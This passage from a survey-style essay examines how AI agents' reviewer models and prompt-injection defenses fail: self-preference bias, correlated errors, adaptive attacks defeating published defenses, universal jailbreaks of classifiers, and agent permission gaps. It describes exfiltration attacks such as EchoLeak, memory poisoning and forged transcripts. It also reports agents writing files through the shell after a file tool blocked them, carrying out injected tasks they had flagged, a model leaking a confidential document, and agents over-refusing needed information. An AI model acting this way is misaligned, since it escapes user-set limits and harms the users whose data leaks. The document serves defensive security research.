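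In one experiment, researchers followed the path from $x$ to $a$ to the reviewer by planting comments in a code repository that led models to write insecure patches, then asking the models whether to approve the patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work.

The bias also made models worse at telling good code from bad. In a new conversation, a working patch had a 99% chance of being rated higher than a broken one. This fell to 92% when the model rated its patch in the next turn and 89% when it did so in the same turn, mainly because it rated broken patches higher. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking it itself. Giving models more time to reason didn't consistently help.

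Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference. The bias came from the structure of the conversation, so a developer can avoid most of it by having a fresh instance do the review. Khullar and colleagues also warn that ordinary tests can miss the bias, because a reviewer tested on another model's code may seem more reliable than it will be when reviewing its own.

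A fresh instance may still favor its own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether programs would pass particular tests, then compared the verdicts with the real results. For each model, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed failures by unrelated models. The ratio was 20 for GPT-5, about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to 1 for Gemma 3 12B. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts overall, so its ratio probably compares two fairly low error rates. On a second benchmark, which tested simple instruction following, most of the differences were not statistically significant.

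A model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program may misunderstand it the same way when checking the program, so these ratios don't necessarily show favoritism. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that models are especially likely to favor their own wrong answers on tasks they do badly.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tried to separate the two explanations. They took cases where a model had to choose between its own wrong answer and a better one, and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the model chose the replacement just as often, it wasn't favoring itself. On average, general difficulty of this kind accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference in earlier experiments, and only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.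 Some bias remained in certain cases, such as Gemma 2 9B, which was about 23 percentage points more likely to choose its own inferior answer on one benchmark.

The distinction matters more to researchers who want to fix the bias than to someone relying on the gate. A bad command runs whether the reviewer approves it because it can't detect the mistake or because it favors its own output.

### When the generator and reviewer fail together

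Suppose that, in some collection of attacks, 20% fool the generator and the reviewer would miss the harmful action in 10%. If these failures are independent, both models fail on 2% of the attacks, since $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$. If every attack that gets past the reviewer also fools the generator, both fail on 10%. The reviewer's overall miss rate is 10% in both cases, but in the second it stops only half of the attacks that fool the generator.

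Most real systems probably fall somewhere in between. If $g$ and $m$ are the two failure rates over the whole collection and $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures, the share of attacks that defeat both is

$$gm + \rho\sqrt{g(1-g)\,m(1-m)}.$$

With $g = 0.2$ and $m = 0.1$, the joint failure rate is $0.02 + 0.12\rho$. Even a correlation of 0.25 raises it from 2% to 5%. Over ten attacks picked at random, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% if the two models' failures are independent and 65% if they coincide as much as possible. An adaptive attacker wouldn't pick at random, and could keep using any attack that had already fooled both models.

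Researchers have mostly measured shared errors on exam questions rather than attacks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had guessed at random among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

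Consulting many models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote was often wrong even when a model had the right answer.

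A reviewer model from a different company may be less independent than it seems. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5 7B to be right more often than Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama answered more questions correctly. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

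None of these studies gives a value of $\rho$ for a generator and reviewer under attack. Kim and colleagues' 60%, for example, is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. But the results make it unsafe to assume that $\rho$ is zero. In a direct security example, McCauley and Schulz (2025) reported in *Same Model, Different Hat* that a generator and a guard built on the same kind of model could be fooled together.

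Zanolini's payment experiment measured shared failures under attack between reviewers, rather than between a generator and a reviewer. Four small models from different companies each checked all three records, and each pairing of model and record counted as one reviewer, for twelve in total. How often two reviewers failed together correlated at 0.70 with whether they read the same record, but at only 0.01 with whether they were the same model. Part of this follows from the design, because an attack planted in one record could reach only the reviewers that read it. Still, a forged record fooled all four models, so changing the model but not the evidence would have helped very little.

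Zanolini therefore proposes counting sources of evidence instead of votes. A payment goes ahead only with approval from reviewers that read at least two different records. In new tests, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule. Both let through about 0.1% of frauds.

The rule still had a weakness, because no rule based on these twelve reviewers' approvals could always distinguish a correct payment from a fraud. One planted note got ten of the reviewers to block correct payments, leaving approvals only from the two that read the invoice. A forged invoice could have led the same two to approve a fraud. Adding a simple program that compared the payment with the vendor file fixed the problem for every attack in the test. Persuasive wording cannot change the program's result, but a forged vendor file could.

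This approach suits payments because companies keep several independent records of what they owe. A coding agent that has just read a web page often has no comparable records. The reviewer may have only the user's request and the proposed command, and adding more reviewers wouldn't provide new evidence about what the command will do.

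## How published defenses fare against adaptive attackers

Testing a defense on a fixed set of attacks measures its average performance against existing attacks, which is useful for comparing two versions of a reviewer. But an attacker needs only one attack that works, so security depends on the best attack they can find.

Let $s(a)$ be the chance that attack $a$ gets past the defense. A test on attacks $a_1, \dots, a_n$ estimates

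$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(a_i),$$

whereas a capable adaptive attacker's success rate is closer to $\max_a s(a)$, where $a$ ranges over every attack they could find, including those missing from the test. If a defense always stops 99 of 100 known attacks and never stops the last one, its tested attack success rate is 1%. Someone who finds the last attack succeeds every time.

Recent models resist most known attacks, so adaptive attacks can have a much higher success rate than known ones. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, attacked two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. In about 50,000 attempts on each model, fixed templates such as ciphers and role-play succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Nearly all the successful jailbreaks came from attacks in which another model rewrote the prompt after each refusal, usually only once or twice.

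### Repeated attempts

A weak attack can also succeed through repetition. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure can be lower or higher. It is lower when some targets are much harder than others. Suppose the 2% average comes from 50 targets, one on which every attempt succeeds and 49 on which every attempt fails. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts on a randomly chosen target still has only a 2% chance of success, because repetition doesn't help against the other 49.

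Claude Opus 4.6 shows a milder version of this effect. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, a single prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The chance that at least one had succeeded rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If attempts were independent, it would have reached 79% after eight. With safeguards on, it was still 57.1% after 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, no attempt succeeded.

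When the attacker learns from each failure, later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first, so the true figure is higher than the formula predicts. A developer therefore can't calculate the long-run risk from a single-attempt success rate, and has to measure it by having someone attack the system repeatedly and adapt after each failure.

### Twelve defenses, four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues did this for 12 published defenses in October 2025, and USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, accepted the work for 2026. Most of the defenses' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The defenses fall into four families:

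- Prompting defenses (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO) add instructions or markers meant to keep the model on the user's task or within its rules.
- Training defenses (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) use a separate model to flag suspicious text.
- Secret-knowledge defenses (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden test and check whether untrusted text changes the result.

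For each defense, the researchers chose the attack methods they thought most likely to work. In one method, a language model proposed attacks and learned from their scores through reinforcement learning. In another, a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries per case. The researchers found gradient-based attacks unreliable and used them only against RPO. They also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people tried to inject instructions into agents and could see each agent's reasoning and tool calls.

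The table shows the success rates of the automated attacks.

| Family | Defense | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI Detector | Above 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Above 90% |
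| Filter | Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Above 80% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted for the user's. That accuracy was about as high as with no defense.

The defenses had looked much stronger against fixed attacks. On AgentDojo, these attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defenses tested there, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The training defenses had taught models to resist attacks like those in the training data, and the adaptive attackers used different kinds.

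The filters failed because many of the successful injections contained nothing plainly suspicious, which is a problem for any reviewer. A filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of ordinary text. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four, already blocked so much of it that the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent fell from 74% to 39%.

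The human results show that a low average success rate is weak evidence of security. At most 2.4% of the submissions against MELON succeeded on any model, yet the participants collectively beat every challenge in the competition. In 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attacked, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively in all of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, which means that much of the group's advantage over the search came from having hundreds of people try.

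### How far the results apply to self-review

Of the 12 defenses, MELON is the closest to self-review, because it runs the agent's own model a second time. Suppose an agent has read a web page and proposed a command that copies the password file. MELON gives the model the same page again, but replaces the user's request with a neutral request to summarise what the tools returned. If the model proposes the same command, the software attributes the command to the page and flags the page as an attack.

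The automated search reached a 76% success rate against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B without knowing how the defense worked. By chance, it found injections that affected the first run but not the second. With the paper and the code, it searched for such injections deliberately and reached 95%. Keeping the defense secret therefore lowered the success rate, but by far too little to rely on.

MELON runs the model twice and uses ordinary software to compare the two sets of tool calls, so the model never gives a verdict. A reviewer that reads the user's request and judges the command might do better or worse. But MELON's failure shows that a second run of the same model can miss an attack even when the software acts on the result reliably.

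The filter results are also indirect evidence. The filters mostly screened the model's input, and three of the four were small classifiers. None of them assessed whether a proposed action suited the user's request, which is what auto mode's classifier does. The automated search also had access to each filter's confidence score, which a deployed reviewer would not normally expose.

The percentages can't be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues tested different defenses with different benchmarks and attacks. They deliberately gave the attackers generous computing resources to find out whether each defense could fail, and left how much effort breaking one takes to later work. They didn't test CaMeL and similar systems, because their fixed plans guarantee that most of the chosen attacks would fail.

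The models themselves have improved since then. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. A more resistant model leaves fewer attacks for a defense to stop, but it doesn't make the defense harder to bypass.

### When the agent's own model looks for attacks

An earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), tested eight defenses on agents built from two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. In one defense, the agent's own model acted as a detector, reading the text that a tool had returned and answering yes or no to whether it contained an attack. Vicuna detected 34% of ordinary injections and Llama detected 72%, but they detected almost none when the researchers added text optimised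 to mislead both the agent and the detector.

This detector shared the agent's weights but read the attacker's text directly, so the test provides little evidence about a reviewer that sees only the request and the proposed action. It does show that using a fresh instance doesn't by itself provide protection if the developer gives that instance the attacker's text.

The adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defenses. Ordinary attacks on the undefended agents succeeded 56% of the time with Vicuna and 9% with Llama. The researchers optimised only the adaptive attacks, so these results are not evidence that the defenses made Llama easier to attack.

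The results for paraphrasing allow a fairer comparison. In this defense, a model rewords untrusted text before the agent reads it, which should break up any optimised string. When the paraphraser was added to the Llama agent, strings optimised against the undefended agent succeeded 8% of the time, while strings optimised to get past the paraphraser succeeded 54% of the time. For Vicuna, optimising against the paraphraser raised the success rate from 53% to 79%.

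Zhan and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the weights of both the agent and the detector, which few real attackers would have against a commercial product. They used 100 test cases and tested each defense alone. They did not test the kind of self-evaluation that Phute and colleagues proposed.

### Attackers who respond over several rounds

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark on the programme of the ICML machine learning conference, used more capable models and gave the attacker no access to the weights. In each of 21 scenarios, an attacking model had up to 15 rounds to make a defending model break a rule, such as keeping a password secret. The attacker could read all the earlier replies, but the defender had no memory of earlier rounds. Three models took turns in both roles, so each row of the table covers 315 contests.

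| Defender | Attacks that succeeded in round 1 | Attacks that succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising at round 15, so these figures are not a ceiling.

Extra attempts alone don't explain the increase. In a separate test on three scenarios, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests when it could see its earlier attempts and the replies, and in none when it couldn't. AI4I found that rewriting added little after the first one or two steps, so the value of a long exchange seems to vary between tasks.

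The averages also combine scenarios with very different results, which matters because an attacker who can choose the task will choose one where the target is weak. When Jain and colleagues ran more contests on two of the scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 revealed the secret password in 30 of 60, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. In a scenario where the attacker forged an update to a paper's review scores, the attack succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 60 contests, against GPT-5.4 in 1 and against Opus in none.

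The researchers then replayed 62 successful attacks word for word. The attacks worked again 67% of the time on the model they had defeated, but only 12% of the time on the other two. A developer who tests a reviewer on attacks collected from other models may therefore get a reassuring result even if the reviewer is vulnerable to attacks aimed at it.

None of the defenders had a separate reviewer, and the tasks involved written decisions instead of real tool use. The benchmark is better evidence of what attackers gain by adapting than of how often a particular gate would fail.

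### The argument from cost

Defenders reply that a breakable defense can still be useful, because most people who want to misuse the model will give up if breaking it takes weeks of skilled work. Nasr and colleagues are stricter, and consider a defense robust only if no adaptive attack defeats it. They accept that some security depends on how much computation an attack takes, as it does for ciphers, but they don't think a defense is robust if a GPU cluster can defeat it in a day.

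By that measure, the filters they tested added very little. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the automated search typically needed 13 queries to find its first successful attack on the undefended agent, 22 with Model Armor and 46 with PIGuard. (These medians leave out the cases where the search never succeeded.)

Constitutional Classifiers are stronger evidence that defenses can work. One classifier checks the user's request, another checks the model's reply as it appears, and either can block the exchange. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). On 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, they reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

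That was still a fixed test, so Anthropic also invited the public to attack the system in a demonstration in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy for getting detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants then did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a fully universal jailbreak and another a borderline one.

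The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the answer's instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could normally have investigated people who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those people found.

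However, 3,700 hours shared among 339 people is only about 11 hours each, and a determined attacker could spend far longer. And once someone finds a universal jailbreak, anyone who receives it can use it with almost no effort until the developer fixes the problem.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks for both Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attack's only feedback was whether each input was blocked. The queries cost a few hundred dollars for each system, but the attack required substantial expertise. AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help.

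AISI acknowledges that Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist attackers with less skill and time, and its result doesn't show that they fail against such attackers. However, the cost of an attack could fall quickly if someone turned the method into a tool that others could run. AISI withheld some details and all of the code for this reason.

### Monitoring many queries together

The automated attack needed hundreds of thousands of queries per system, a weakness that defenders can exploit. AISI ran it on accounts that were exempt from enforcement, and expects that an ordinary account would have been banned after so many flagged requests. It therefore recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions, in addition to classifying each one separately. Lakera, an AI security company, similarly advises developers to use session history to identify suspicious users early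 and block them.

The earlier calculation shows why closing accounts can help. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds 87% of the time. If the provider closes the account after ten attempts, the success rate falls to 18%. An attacker who can open ten accounts can still make all 100 attempts, unless the provider can link the accounts.

Jain and colleagues found some direct evidence that memory helps the defender. In three scenarios, attacks succeeded 57% of the time when the defending model started afresh each round, and 31% when it could see the earlier rounds. When the researchers also told the attacker to exploit the continuing conversation, the rate fell to 15%. The defending model only had to remember one conversation, which is simpler than finding one attacker among millions of users.

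Monitoring is less useful against prompt injection, because the attacker can rehearse on their own copy of the agent, and the victim's account then shows only one request with no suspicious history. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, two-thirds succeeded again, which suggests that rehearsing on the same model works well. The provider might notice the rehearsals in the attacker's account, but not if the agent and the reviewer are open models running on the attacker's computer.

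Monitoring across queries is also partly an audit, because it can stop an attacker's next attempt but can't undo one that has already succeeded. That may be acceptable for a chatbot if a harmful project needs many answers, but with an agent, a single command may be enough to leak passwords.

### Newer classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., January 2026) describes how Anthropic redesigned its classifiers after further testing. Attackers had found ways to make a harmful reply look innocent when read without the request. The new "exchange" classifier therefore evaluates the two together.

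Brown and colleagues favored hiding the prompt from the reviewer. The case for this is weaker when the attacker knows the prompt is hidden, because the attacker can exploit what the reviewer can't see.

Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds a first stage that needs less compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. In the final version, this first stage is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the generator's internal state while it writes. The probe is a little like self-review because it uses the generator's own processing, but it doesn't prompt the generator for a judgment. The paper argues that this internal state is harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's written output.

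The table shows how often human testers found a high-risk vulnerability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
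| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage classifier with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The final version also blocks 0.05% of ordinary traffic and adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with almost 24% for the first generation. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of testing.

These are good results, but they depend on very few successful attacks. 198,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities at the first system's rate and about two at the rate of the two-stage version without the probe. Finding only one is therefore encouraging, but not strong evidence that the probe made the system more robust.

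Another reason for caution is that experts working outside the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools, although nobody in the program did. Humans did the 1,700 hours of testing on the final version, so that testing doesn't establish how it would fare against an automated attack like AISI's. AISI says Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed measures against its attack.

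Developers could make such attacks harder by hiding the classifier's decision, but users dislike this. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic planned to alter some Fable 5 requests about AI development without telling the user, then reversed the decision within 48 hours of a strong negative reaction. Requests that trigger the classifiers now visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8, so users know what happened, but attackers also learn whether each attempt got through.

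### Checking each action against the user's request

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) argues that most defenses fail because they look for text that resembles an attack, which the attacker can reword. It proposes using the user's request as the reference point instead, because the attacker can't change it.

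The RETA defense trains an agent to reason in writing after each tool result. The agent has to point out any attempt in the result to redirect it and explain how its next tool call follows from the user's request alone. This is close to self-review in the same conversation, except that the check is part of the agent's own decision and no separate component can block the action.

The training has two stages. In the first, an attacking model generates injections against an undefended agent, with rewards for succeeding and for using strategies unlike those it has already found. In the second, the agent trains on these injections, with rewards for rejecting the attacker's task, completing the user's task and reasoning properly.

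The reward for variety addresses a problem that He and colleagues saw in a pilot. Without the reward, the attacking model settled on two templates, and training on them raised the success rate of one unfamiliar type of attack from 26% to 31%.

The researchers tested RETA against six automated attackers that observed the agent's behavior and revised their injections. The table gives the average success rate of the six attacks and the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when it was not under attack.

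| Defense | Attack success, Qwen3-4B | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B | Tasks completed, Qwen3-4B | Tasks completed, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 14.2% | 61.9% | 48.5% |
| PIGuard | 33.8% | 18.8% | 63.9% | 45.4% |
| MELON | 20.8% | 14.6% | 54.6% | 43.3% |
| MetaSecAlign | 12.5% | 5.0% | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 3.8% | 60.8% | 45.4% |

RETA had the lowest average attack success rate on both models and little downside in ordinary use. The most effective single attack against it succeeded 7.5% of the time. PIGuard gave no protection against adaptive attacks, although it had limited fixed attacks on Qwen to a 3.3% success rate.

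An average over six attacks can understate the risk, since an attacker can try all of them. Each attack ran on the same 40 cases, so the 2.9% average on Qwen represents seven successes in 240 runs. Three of those came from the most effective attack. Someone who used all six would have succeeded in at least three and at most seven of the 40 cases, or 7.5% to 17.5%.

The attackers also seem to have been fairly weak. Even in cases chosen because the undefended agent was vulnerable, the attacks succeeded against that agent only 32% of the time on Qwen and 14% on Llama. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded every time against undefended agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The models differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but RETA hasn't yet been tested against an attack that strong. The RETA tests also covered only small models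 and single sessions, and He and colleagues didn't compare RETA with systems like CaMeL.

In some of the remaining failures, the agent was too suspicious. It refused to use information from a tool result even when the user's task required it, and left the task unfinished. In others, the agent correctly wrote that the injected task was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway, much as Ding and colleagues had seen with jailbreaks. A separate gate acting on the agent's written judgment could have stopped those actions.

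## Whether the reviewer sees every action

Suppose a perfect reviewer checks every shell command. In the running example, it blocks the command that would copy the password file to the attacker's server. But the agent can also fetch web pages without review, and a web address can contain data. The agent could therefore still send the passwords to the attacker by requesting a page from the attacker's site and including them in the address.

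Let $u$ be the share of harmful effects that happen by a path the reviewer doesn't watch, and $m$ its miss rate on the rest. The overall miss rate is

$$u + (1-u)\,m.$$

A better reviewer lowers only $m$. If $u$ is 20%, cutting $m$ from 10% to zero lowers the overall miss rate from 28% to 20%. An adaptive attacker will also look for a path the reviewer doesn't see. Once every attack uses such a path, $u$ is 1 and a better reviewer makes no difference.

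### Checks inside individual tools

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li and colleagues look for gaps in coding agents by comparing them to operating systems. Both manage files, start processes, load extensions and save their state, and operating systems have acquired protections for each of these jobs over five decades. The researchers took 116 mechanisms in 19 subsystems from standard textbooks and checked whether current agents have a counterpart for each.

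They found an equivalent for only 11 of the 116 mechanisms. Four of those are protections, and all four act at the boundary between the agent and the computer. They found no equivalent for 65, most of them protections, such as separate levels of privilege or a log that the agent can't rewrite. Another 26 exist in a weak form, where the protection depends on the model obeying or on a check that can be bypassed. The remaining 14 work too differently for the usual security reasoning to apply.

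Most of these verdicts rest on documentation and design, but the researchers tested 25 of the mechanisms in 13 experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They ran all three agents in isolated containers with the same model. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued tool calls directly, to show what the software blocks regardless of what a model decides. In other runs, the model chose its own actions. The experiments confirmed 16 verdicts, refined seven and changed two from "missing" to "weak".

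The main finding is that checks sit in individual tools rather than around the whole process. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder even with permission checks off, but its shell tool allowed them. When the model chose its own actions, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. The experiment had no attacker, and the model used the shell only to finish its task.

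Network access showed the same pattern. The built-in fetch tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check which server a request is going to, but a shell command reached an internal server under all three agents. When the model chose its own actions, it reached the server in all five runs with Codex CLI, one of five with Gemini CLI and none with Claude Code. The zero is because the model never tried in Claude Code; the software did not block it.

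These experiments show where the checks are, but they don't measure how often an attack would succeed. The file experiment used a mode with approvals off, whereas by default Codex CLI confines the agent with a sandbox and Claude Code asks the user for approval.

One result favors model-based reviewers. A reviewer that crashes could let every action through, so Li and colleagues tested the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex CLI with five kinds of failed reply, such as an empty answer or a dropped connection. Both blocked the action every time.

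A developer might try to close the shell route by adding a rule to the agent's prompt that forbids using the shell to write outside the project. Li and colleagues argue that such a rule meets none of Anderson's requirements. It doesn't provide complete mediation, because the model may not follow it. It isn't tamper-resistant, because the attacker's text reaches the model in the same input and can override it. It isn't verifiable, because its effect depends on a neural network whose behavior nobody can check in advance. The rule may still make the unwanted action rarer, but the agent can still perform it.

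### Exempt actions and overlapping tools

Developers deliberately exempt some actions from review to save time and money. Auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project, and Codex's Auto-review reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox.

An edit to a project file can take effect before anyone looks at it, which weakens the argument that project edits can be exempt because the developer can inspect and undo them. Suppose the attacker's page gets the agent to change the project's build script. If the agent then runs the script, auto mode has some protection, because Anthropic instructs the classifier to evaluate what the agent wrote to a file as well as the command that runs it. If the user runs the build instead, the classifier has no tool call to review.

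Overlapping tools create unintended gaps. If an agent can write files in four ways, the developer needs four checks that agree, and every new extension may add another way. The agent will tend to find the weakest check, even without malice, because it treats a refusal from one tool as an obstacle to the task. A check in the file system would cover all the tools.

### Effects inside an approved command

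A reviewed command may start other programs that aren't reviewed. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an approved command that installed the packages for Vite, a web development tool. The installation also ran a project setup script, which wrote a file. The approval named the command correctly but didn't mention the file.

The researchers compared 111 approval records with what happened when the commands ran, using six broad kinds of effect, such as writing files and using the network. In 40 cases, the record left out at least one kind of effect that occurred. That fell to 17 when they added the usual effects of each type of command, and to 13 when they also used the configuration files available before the command ran.

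A more intelligent reviewer can't solve this problem if it sees only the record. Suppose two projects use the same installation command, but one of them contains a malicious setup script. The reviewer's input is identical for both. If it approves that input with probability $p$, it is right about the harmless project with probability $p$ and about the malicious one with probability $1-p$, so it can't be reliably right about both. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

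The reviewer therefore needs evidence about effects. In a test on 17 further workflows, Zhang and colleagues predicted each command's effects from its configuration and added the predictions to the record. This reduced omitted effects from 10 to 3.

The alternative is to run the command in isolation first, as Wu and colleagues do with Caper. In two of their cases, auto mode approved a deployment tool that also overwrote source code, and a database update that also deleted three tables. Caper's reports showed the damage in both. The typical report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record of the run. The whole check cost 1.9 cents per task instead of 1.7, and the median review time barely changed.

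### Sub-agents, memory and resumed sessions

If a reviewer watches only the main agent, that agent can avoid review by delegating an action to a sub-agent. In all three products that Li and colleagues tested, sub-agents had the same permissions as their parents, contrary to the principle of least privilege. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project exactly when its parent could. Auto mode reduces the risk by applying its checks to sub-agents as well.

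An approval can also apply more widely than the user expects. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, assumes that an approval covers only the agent and session for which the user gave it. Claude Code's settings don't fully specify this scope, and the software let sub-agents use the main agent's approvals. In a constructed test, it also accepted an approval from a different session. Wang stopped both problems with a token that ties each approval to one agent, one session and one set of arguments.

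The token gave almost no protection against effects inside a command. In one test, the user approved a `git commit`, which saves selected changes to the project's history. Wang had planted a script in the project that automatically added other changed files at each commit. In 9 of 20 runs (45%), the commit included an edit that the user hadn't meant to save, even though every detail that the token checks was correct. Because the script was planted, the 45% doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary projects.

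Background processes can also go unnoticed. When the agent in Claude Code used a tool to stop a background task, the tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running.

Stored notes let an attack carry over from one session to another. In all three products, text that the agent wrote to its memory file reappeared in the model's input at the start of the next session. In the running example, the attacker's page might get the agent to save a note about where to send backups. A week later, the agent reads the note while doing an unrelated task. A reviewer looking for the source of the instruction finds no web page in the new session. Deleting the memory file doesn't fully remove the note, because the saved transcript still contains a copy.

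Resumed sessions have a more direct weakness. Li and colleagues inserted a forged record into each product's saved transcript, and in all eight runs for each product, the software loaded it as a message from the user when the session resumed. Auto mode's classifier relies on the user's messages to decide what the user has authorised, so a forged message could make a harmful action look permitted, though the researchers didn't test whether it would change a verdict. An attacker would first need to write to the transcript file. The agents in Claude Code and Codex CLI could do this with permission checks off, but permission settings did not carry over to the resumed session.

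### Answers that act when displayed

A chatbot's answer can cause harm without any tool call, because the program that displays it may act on part of the text. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses such a case in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's work email and files.

The attacker only had to send the victim an email. Later, when the victim asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions hidden in it. Its answer included a reference to an image, with confidential data in the image's address. The application automatically fetched the image to display it, and that request sent the data to the attacker without the victim clicking on anything.

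The attack got past a Microsoft classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed external links from answers, and a browser rule that limited which sites images could load from. The browser rule failed because an approved Microsoft service forwarded requests to other sites. A list of approved destinations therefore provides complete mediation only if nothing on the list forwards data elsewhere.

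Aim Security, the company that discovered EchoLeak, reported it to Microsoft privately in early 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May and said there was no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

A reviewer that watches only tool calls would have had no outgoing action to block. A reviewer that checks answers could have caught the leak, but only if it read the underlying markup and knew that the application would fetch the image. It is safer to treat displaying an answer as an action, and to have ordinary software refuse to load outside images whose addresses the model wrote.

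Where a request originates also matters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request carrying the stolen data might never appear in the user's browser or in the employer's monitoring of staff computers. The researchers who found the attack reported that it worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

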